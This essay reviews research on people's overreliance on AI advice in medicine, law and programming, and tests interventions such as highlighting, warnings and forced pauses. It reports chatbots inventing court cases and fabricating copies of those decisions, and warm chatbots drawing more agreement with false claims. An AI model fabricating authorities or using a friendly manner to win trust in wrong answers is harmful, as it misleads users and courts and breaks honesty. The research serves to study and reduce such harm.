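A trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a ready-made recommendation from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference works. Half of the doctors had unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.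 According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
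| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large, because the other three cases came with sound advice. If the second group scored 84.9% on those three, it must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones.

The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. But every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. No group worked without AI either, so it is hard to tell how many of the 23 points lost on the flawed cases were due to harm from bad advice, and how many to missing the help that good advice would have given. If the doctors would have scored 74% on those cases by themselves, about 11 points were missed help and 12 were harm. If they would have scored 62%, the bad advice did no harm.

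Other evidence suggests that some of the loss in accuracy was harm caused by wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell well below the baseline when the AI gave them wrong advice.

### Doctors who gained little from a better model

Doctors may also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their normal resources, and the rest had only those resources. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

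The doctors with ChatGPT scored only 2 points higher than the unaided doctors, while the model scored 18 points higher. That would be a weight of advice of about 0.11, much lower than the typical figure of about a third when people adjust their estimates towards another person's.

The doctors seem to have relied too little on GPT-4, but Goh and colleagues did not measure how often doctors saw correct advice and rejected it. The researchers suggest that the doctors' prompts may explain the result. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, over three runs, when given the full case, the questions and a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts without any training, and nine of the 25 in the ChatGPT group had used it at most once before, so many of them may not have seen answers that good. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for listing the findings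 for and against each diagnosis, including obvious ones that a doctor in a hurry may leave out.

The two trials are compatible because the doctors in Pakistan received a finished recommendation for each case, while the American doctors had to get one from the chatbot. A doctor who accepts any recommendation that seems reasonable would lose a lot in the first trial and might gain little in the second.

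### Why an invented case looks right to a lawyer

A legal citation lists the parties to a case and where to find the decision, usually by volume, page, court and year. A language model can produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that never happened.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about material that AI made up, summarises the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*. Passengers do sue airlines, so these names fit the context. Legal training would help a lawyer notice a badly formed citation, but these were well formed.

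A lawyer's memory doesn't help much either, because there are too many real cases to know. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that CourtListener, a free legal database, holds more than 18 million citations. Lawyers constantly read about cases they have never heard of, so an unfamiliar name is no reason for suspicion. But anyone can paste a citation into CourtListener and see within about a minute whether the case exists. A layperson who does this is better protected against invented cases than an experienced lawyer who only reads the citation.

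Checking a chatbot's answer requires a source other than the chatbot. When the court and the other side challenged the citations in *Mata*, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Under the earlier rule for when to check, these failures are hard to explain as a sensible way to save time. Suppose a lawyer who files an invented case loses 100 hours to hearings, apologies and missed work, and a one-minute lookup always exposes an invented case. The lookup is then worth doing if the chance that the case is invented exceeds 1 in 6,000. A lawyer who skips the lookup must either think the risk is almost zero or not be weighing it at all.

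Being caught doesn't always stop lawyers from citing cases that AI made up. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer in Alabama who learned that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent. He promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

### How often courts find invented material

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin does not think the number of cases is large, and credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

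Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. This difference doesn't show that legal training protects people, because the counts don't account for how many AI-assisted documents each group files. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

Other legal mistakes are harder to find. The first two columns below follow Hicks, and the third considers how much a lawyer's knowledge adds.

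| Mistake | What catches it | How much legal expertise helps |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | Very little |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case carefully | A lot |
| Another court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision | Less, since the tool does most of the work |
| The argument gives up a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute | It is essential |

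If better models mainly remove the mistakes that lawyers can find by looking up citations, those checks will catch fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors will need an expert's attention.

### A brief with four missing cases

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer over one such brief and misconduct in other matters. The court's news service gives the sequence of events in Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026):

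1. In April 2025, the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a security company's lawsuit. The company's lawyer filed a brief opposing the request.
2. About two weeks after that, the city told the court that four cases in the brief did not exist and that some quotations did not appear in the decisions cited.
3. The court couldn't find the four cases either. It gave the lawyer until September to supply copies or explain why that was impossible.
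4. The lawyer filed 1,395 pages and said that they contained every case cited in the brief. The four cases were not there.
5. At a hearing, the lawyer first offered three other cases with different years, different courts or slightly different names. When the judge asked, the lawyer admitted using AI to draft the brief and being unable to find the four cases.

The federal court ordered the lawyer to pay $7,500. It also found that the brief misrepresented the legal significance of seven other cases. Looking up the citations would have exposed four of the eleven faulty cases, but someone would have had to read the other seven to find the errors.

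The city's lawyers had good reason to look for mistakes in the brief, and they quickly found the invented cases. It is less clear why the lawyer who filed it missed them. The lawyer may have read the draft and found nothing odd, or may not have examined it at all. The lawyer's later evasions are evidence about honesty and don't show how closely the lawyer read the draft.

### Two invented cases and several lawyers

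In Britain, more than one lawyer failed to notice that two cases were invented. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Sweeting (2026) ruled on appeals by two people Romania wanted extradited. English law allows extradition in such cases only for a sentence of at least four months. The dispute was whether a sentence covering several offences could count as a whole, as the House of Lords had held in *Pilecki v Poland*.

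The Law Gazette reports that the Crown Prosecution Service cited two nonexistent cases to show that courts still followed *Pilecki*, and that a junior barrister repeated them in a later document. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that nobody noticed them when a judge considered whether to let the appeals go ahead. According to the AI Incident Database, the first document dates from June 2025 and the false citations came to light before the hearing in February 2026. The prosecutors blamed a reviewing lawyer's inadequate checks.

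Expertise may have made these citations harder to doubt. A specialist would expect to find cases that followed *Pilecki*, so two more that supported the same familiar conclusion would not seem suspicious. The judge dismissed the appeals and said that the false citations had not affected the result.

Adding reviewers also protects less than one might expect. If three lawyers each had an even chance of catching an invented case and each checked independently, the case would get past all three one time in eight. If the second and third didn't check because they assumed the first had, it would get through half the time.

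### Students who lost track of their own code

Programmers can run what the AI produces, which gives them a quick test that doctors and lawyers often lack, but they can still lose the ability to judge it. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams of four or five, using AI throughout. The researchers surveyed them three times and held four focus groups.

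Some students described gradually handing decisions to AI. They first let it decide how the parts of the system should fit together, then accepted code they could no longer evaluate. When something went wrong, they were stuck with a program they had created but did not understand, so they relied on AI even more. They felt ashamed and frustrated, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Their accounts suggested that they were under pressure from unfamiliar technology, deadlines they couldn't control, and an expectation that they would use AI.

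Other students kept their judgment or regained it. They already knew the technologies involved or took the time to learn them, and they changed how they worked with AI:

- They had it work in small steps that they could test.
- They edited its plan before it wrote any code.
- They kept each chat to one problem and started a new chat when the AI went off track.
- They wrote standing instructions for it.
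- They asked it to explain the code it had written.

Relaxed deadlines, along with a lecture and a lab session on working with AI, seem to have given some students room to do this.

Testing small steps is the only item on this list that clearly checks the code against something outside the AI. Most of the others can help students notice mistakes by making the output shorter or easier to follow. Asking for an explanation is riskier, because explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Kim's experiment.

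These are students' own accounts from one course, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught or which strategy worked best. Still, the researchers could detect the surrender only from what students said in their own words, not from their multiple-choice answers, so surveys of how programmers use AI may miss it too.

Experience alone may not stop people from accepting AI answers that only seem good enough. Cassee and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students in which those who trusted and routinely used AI reported less mental engagement. Neither experience with AI nor time spent in academia protected them against this. In another study they cite, AI let students with a middling grasp of an unfamiliar program complete a change to it that similar students without AI did not complete. Working code is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted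 it understands it.

### When an agent delivers a day's work at once

The problem grows when an AI agent works through a long task before anyone looks at the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents act and write faster than people can meaningfully review. An agent may also ask for permission so often that users approve its requests without reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

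A rough calculation shows how the value of expertise changes. Suppose a reviewer has two hours and can read 300 lines of code an hour. Automatic tests catch 60% of the errors, and the reviewer is equally likely to notice an error whether or not the tests caught it. An average reviewer notices 50% of the errors in the code they read, and an expert notices 80%.

| Lines delivered | Share read | Errors caught by tests and an average reviewer | Errors caught by tests and an expert |
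|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| 1,200 | 50% | 70% | 76% |
| 6,000 | 10% | 62% | 63% |

The expert's greater skill at spotting flaws adds 12 percentage points with 600 lines of code but only about one with 6,000, because at that length neither reviewer reads most of the code and the tests do nearly all the checking.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on this kind of shortcut. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts.

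Running a test is verification, but the result depends on where the expected answer came from. Suppose the law sets a deposit deadline of twenty-one days, but an agent writes a program that uses thirty and a test that expects thirty. The program will pass that test, but it would fail one written by a person who had read the law. Tests can also cover too little. In Wen's experiment, one student's program passed all of the student's tests but failed most of the full set.

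An expert can still help a great deal by choosing what to read. If the expert in the table picks the 600 lines that contain half the errors, reading and testing together catch 76% of all errors instead of 63%. Deciding which tests the program needs may help even more. Both require understanding how the program works, and reviewers may lose that understanding as agents write more of it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

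### Where expertise helps most

Experts are best protected on material they know well. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI advice than specialists and senior staff do. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. They may feel like experts and so see no need to check, but lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

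General knowledge about AI protects people less than expertise in the subject they are asking about. Scientific American mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, whose author acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed.

Short output helps experts catch mistakes because they can examine all of it. A radiologist can look at one whole image, and a programmer can follow one small change, but neither can give the same attention to hundreds at once.

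An easy outside check helps most when errors are hard to spot by reading, as with legal citations. Medicine has fewer such checks, but researchers are trying to create them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The light gave them a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, although it would not help if all the models made the same mistake.

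Even a specialist can miss an error if their knowledge doesn't closely match the question. A housing lawyer who practises where the tenant lives would probably notice that the thirty-day limit is wrong, but one from a place where the limit is thirty days might accept the answer more readily than the tenant did.

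## What happens when people are given sources, warnings or forced pauses

The tenant can't master housing law for one letter, but the company behind the chatbot can change what the tenant sees. It could colour "thirty days" red, put a search button beside the answer, use a less friendly tone, or ask the tenant to guess the limit first. Each change affects a different part of how the tenant judges the answer, so whether it works also tests one of the four views.

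| Change | What it alters | View that most expects it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight doubtful facts | Makes a hidden error noticeable | People look for flaws and accept what passes |
| Put web search beside the chatbot | Makes checking cheaper | People check when it is worth the effort |
| Use a less friendly manner | Removes a misleading sign of reliability | AI writing defeats sound checking |
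| Make people answer first | Interrupts automatic acceptance | Cognitive surrender |

A general warning may make people look more closely or expect more errors, but it doesn't show them where an error is.

### Colouring doubtful numbers red

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people made five such comparisons with either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool based on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the average time from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and its users did as well as the search engine users on the first four comparisons. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared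 with 47% of those with the AI tool.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer to the fifth comparison, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them then asked about a single car or measurement. The wrong cargo space figure was plausible and had no visible flaw, so this result fits both scanning and surrender.

The second experiment used colour to mark numbers that might be wrong. All 120 participants used an AI tool based on GPT-3, which was likely to make a mistake on the last of three comparisons. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less when writing them, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green. On the last comparison, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

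The colour highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who saw highlighting and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was likely to be wrong. In the plain-text group, 19 people began this way on both comparisons, and only two asked a useful follow-up question on either.

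This is good evidence against the strict view that people ignore what an answer contains. Participants earned no bonus for accuracy, yet many acted on a flaw once they could see it. The result also fits the cost-benefit view, because a red number suggests a higher chance of error and asking another question takes little effort. But about half of the 31 people didn't follow up.

The experiment also favoured highlighting more than everyday use would. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison, so anyone who asked again got good information, whereas an ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake. The colours also flag an error only if the model gave it a low probability. If a model gave "thirty" a high probability, the tenant's wrong number would stay unmarked or even turn green.

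### A search button beside the chatbot

Links help only people who open them, and most of Kim's participants never did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking even easier. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

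Even so, 63 people never opened an ordinary website, and another 82 opened one for every question. Only the remaining 54 checked some answers and not others, although 115 people said in written comments that they checked only under certain conditions.

This all-or-nothing pattern may still fit the cost-benefit view, even though that view expects people to choose which answers to check. All six questions carried the same reward of ten pence and took similar effort to look up, so someone weighing effort against reward might reasonably treat them alike. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to open outside websites, and people were also more likely to open them when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They seem to have responded to the risk of error as they saw it, but they judged that risk poorly, since they were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot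 was wrong.

Participants still relied on the chatbot despite the button. By the paper's estimates, their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Since everyone had the button, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

People who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many websites credit Asian elephants, as the chatbot did when it was wrong. A participant who searched could easily find a page with the same mistake. An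 official page that states the deposit rule would help the tenant more.

People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI with another. The evidence for that advice is weak, because individuals were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual. People who use several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

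### What a friendly manner does

Half of Yazan's participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same answers as the neutral one but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral chatbot. Warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, because the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper, however, treats the effect as a special danger when a chatbot is wrong. Warmth had no reliable effect on how often participants checked, and only seven mentioned it in their comments.

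A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try a health assistant that gave them false information. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. The researchers' explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment, but are less likely to think of this when a machine is conversational.

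These results support the view that otherwise useful habits of judgment mislead people when they read AI writing, since a model can easily produce warmth as well as fluency. The results also show that people respond to more than plausibility. If they judged an answer only by its flaws, an exclamation mark and an emoji should make no difference.

Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check the claim. One group had no way to check, one saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one could click a button to verify it, and one had to click the button to continue. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

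People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, although including a group that had to click partly addresses this problem. A more serious limitation is that the assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether a verification button would also make people doubt true answers.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Most large chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this notice with a much fuller warning. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk of language models, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one example, the AI assumed that a person planning a family had a husband. Some participants also read cards on how language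 models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about risks specific to health lowered it more than cards about general risks, while the explanations of how models work made no reliable difference. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. People who saw the cards rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the notice, and the difference could be due to chance.

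Participants' comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that some responses had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Because the next answer comes without a card, someone who needs flaws pointed out will have the same difficulty with it.

Among people who saw only the notice, those who scored lowest on two questions about language models trusted the models most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards narrowed the gaps in trust and certainty between low and high scorers. Only people with better knowledge of AI became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards.

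Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results don't show whether anyone would have accepted fewer wrong answers. They also didn't include a group with no notice, so the experiment can't show what the standard notice achieves. McVerry's account of the warning icon suggests that the notice achieves very little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

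### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause can interrupt a hasty decision. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which people make their own prediction before they see the AI's.

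Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer could help in two ways. It requires people to form an answer of their own, and it can make a possible error easier to spot when the two answers differ. A tenant who has just guessed "about three weeks" will notice that the AI's answer of "thirty days" is different.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. Raees and Papangelis also list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. In Buçinca's research, the designs that worked best were often the most frustrating to use, which gives companies a reason not to use them. Forcing also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence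 of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If the problem is that people don't stop to think, a forced pause should help this group most.

Answering first does not strongly protect people from being swayed by a language model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people guessed first and still moved towards the model's answer. Moving is often sensible when the model is more accurate, as in one group here, where people who used the model were less accurate than the model alone. Another group also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better when the model's own guess was wrong but no better overall, much like Si's participants who saw two opposing explanations.

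Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a different kind of forcing, in which people answer questions about the AI's work after seeing it. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each one, GPT-4o had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use. Some then had to answer questions before giving a final rating and written feedback:

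- One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- One group named the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- One group did both.
- A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the "what if" question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". But in the paper's adjusted analysis, people who answered that question were less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback.

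Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it was associated with more missed errors. Feeling that you have thought hard is evidently a poor sign that you have found the mistake. The questions may also have directed attention to the wrong place, since someone who explains the assumption behind step five won't necessarily notice that the plan is missing a necessary step. Other questions may work better. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

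Forcing people to stop and think has not worked consistently. This suggests that people accept many wrong answers because they can't find what is wrong even when they think about the answer.

### Less overreliance, but less use of good advice

An intervention can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more of everything. To find out whether that happens, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions on 400 people. Each person attempted two hard logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

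- Plain advice gave an answer with a short explanation.
- A disclaimer after the same text reminded people to verify it, because the AI might not know their full situation.
- Highlighting marked words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability.
- A hidden answer left out the recommendation, so that people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning.

The researchers chose the advice at random, and half of the puzzle advice was wrong. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it, and advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate.

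| Form of advice | Puzzles: followed good advice | Puzzles: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

All the groups gave their own answers before seeing the advice, yet the group given plain advice still followed more than half of the bad advice on the puzzles. Answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, may have helped, but people still often relied on the advice too much.

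The trade-off was clearest when the AI's answer was hidden. On the jars, hiding it cut the use of bad advice by 28 percentage points and the use of good advice by 24. People had to do a final calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and many apparently decided not to bother. The cost-benefit view predicts this, because the design made relying on the AI harder without making its errors easier to find. On the puzzles, highlighting and hiding the answer both reduced the use of bad advice. The use of good advice also fell, but those drops could be due to chance.

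Highlighting worked much better in Spatharioti's experiment than in Bo's, probably because the red marked the measurement that was likely to be wrong, and people could ask again. In Bo's experiment, it marked any improbable word, which might just be unusual wording in a sound argument, and participants couldn't look anything up.

The plain disclaimer was the only intervention that made people reliably better at separating good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic puzzles, possibly because people can check a puzzle by working through it again but learn little by looking at a jar for longer. The result may be a fluke, since it only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons with the plain advice without adjusting for their number, and about two would pass by chance even if no intervention worked. They also warn that people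 may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see under every answer.

None of the interventions reliably changed people's final accuracy. On the puzzles, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct.

The trade-off is worthwhile only if the advice is bad often enough. If the table's figures are accurate, highlighting on the puzzles made people 14 percentage points less likely to follow good advice and 18 points less likely to follow bad advice. It would therefore lead to more correct decisions only if at least 44% of the advice people disagreed with was bad. For the hidden answer, the threshold is about 30% on the puzzles and 46% on the jars. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong makes such interventions look better than they would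 with a chatbot that is usually right.

### When more doubt means fewer right answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A reader rejects 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A strong warning then doubles both rates, to 40% and 20%. The warning's effect on the final number of correct answers depends on what the reader does after rejecting an answer.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
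|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 810 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Answers rejected | 110 | 220 |
| Correct in the end, if the reader guesses instead and is right half the time | 865 | 830 |
| Correct in the end, if the reader looks it up and is right 90% of the time | 909 | 918 |

Overreliance falls by a quarter in both cases, from 80 accepted errors to 60. But a reader who falls back on guessing ends up with 35 fewer correct answers, because the guesses correct 10 errors but replace 45 right answers with wrong ones.

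In general, let *a* be the chance that the reader is right after rejecting an answer. With *e* as the chatbot's error rate and *d* and *f* as the shares of wrong and right answers that the reader rejects, more doubt raises total accuracy when:

e × (rise in d) × a > (1 − e) × (rise in f) × (1 − a)

With the numbers above, a reader who guesses would benefit from the warning only if the chatbot were wrong more than a third of the time. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the reader needs to be right at least 82% of the time after rejecting an answer. A tenant who doubts the answer "thirty days" probably won't be right that often from memory, but will be after checking the official page.

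The warning leads to 110 more lookups but only 9 more correct answers. If each lookup takes five minutes, that is about an hour for every extra correct answer. A signal that singled out wrong answers would require far fewer lookups. If the reader rejected 40% of the wrong answers but still only 10% of the right ones, 20 more lookups would produce 18 more correct answers.
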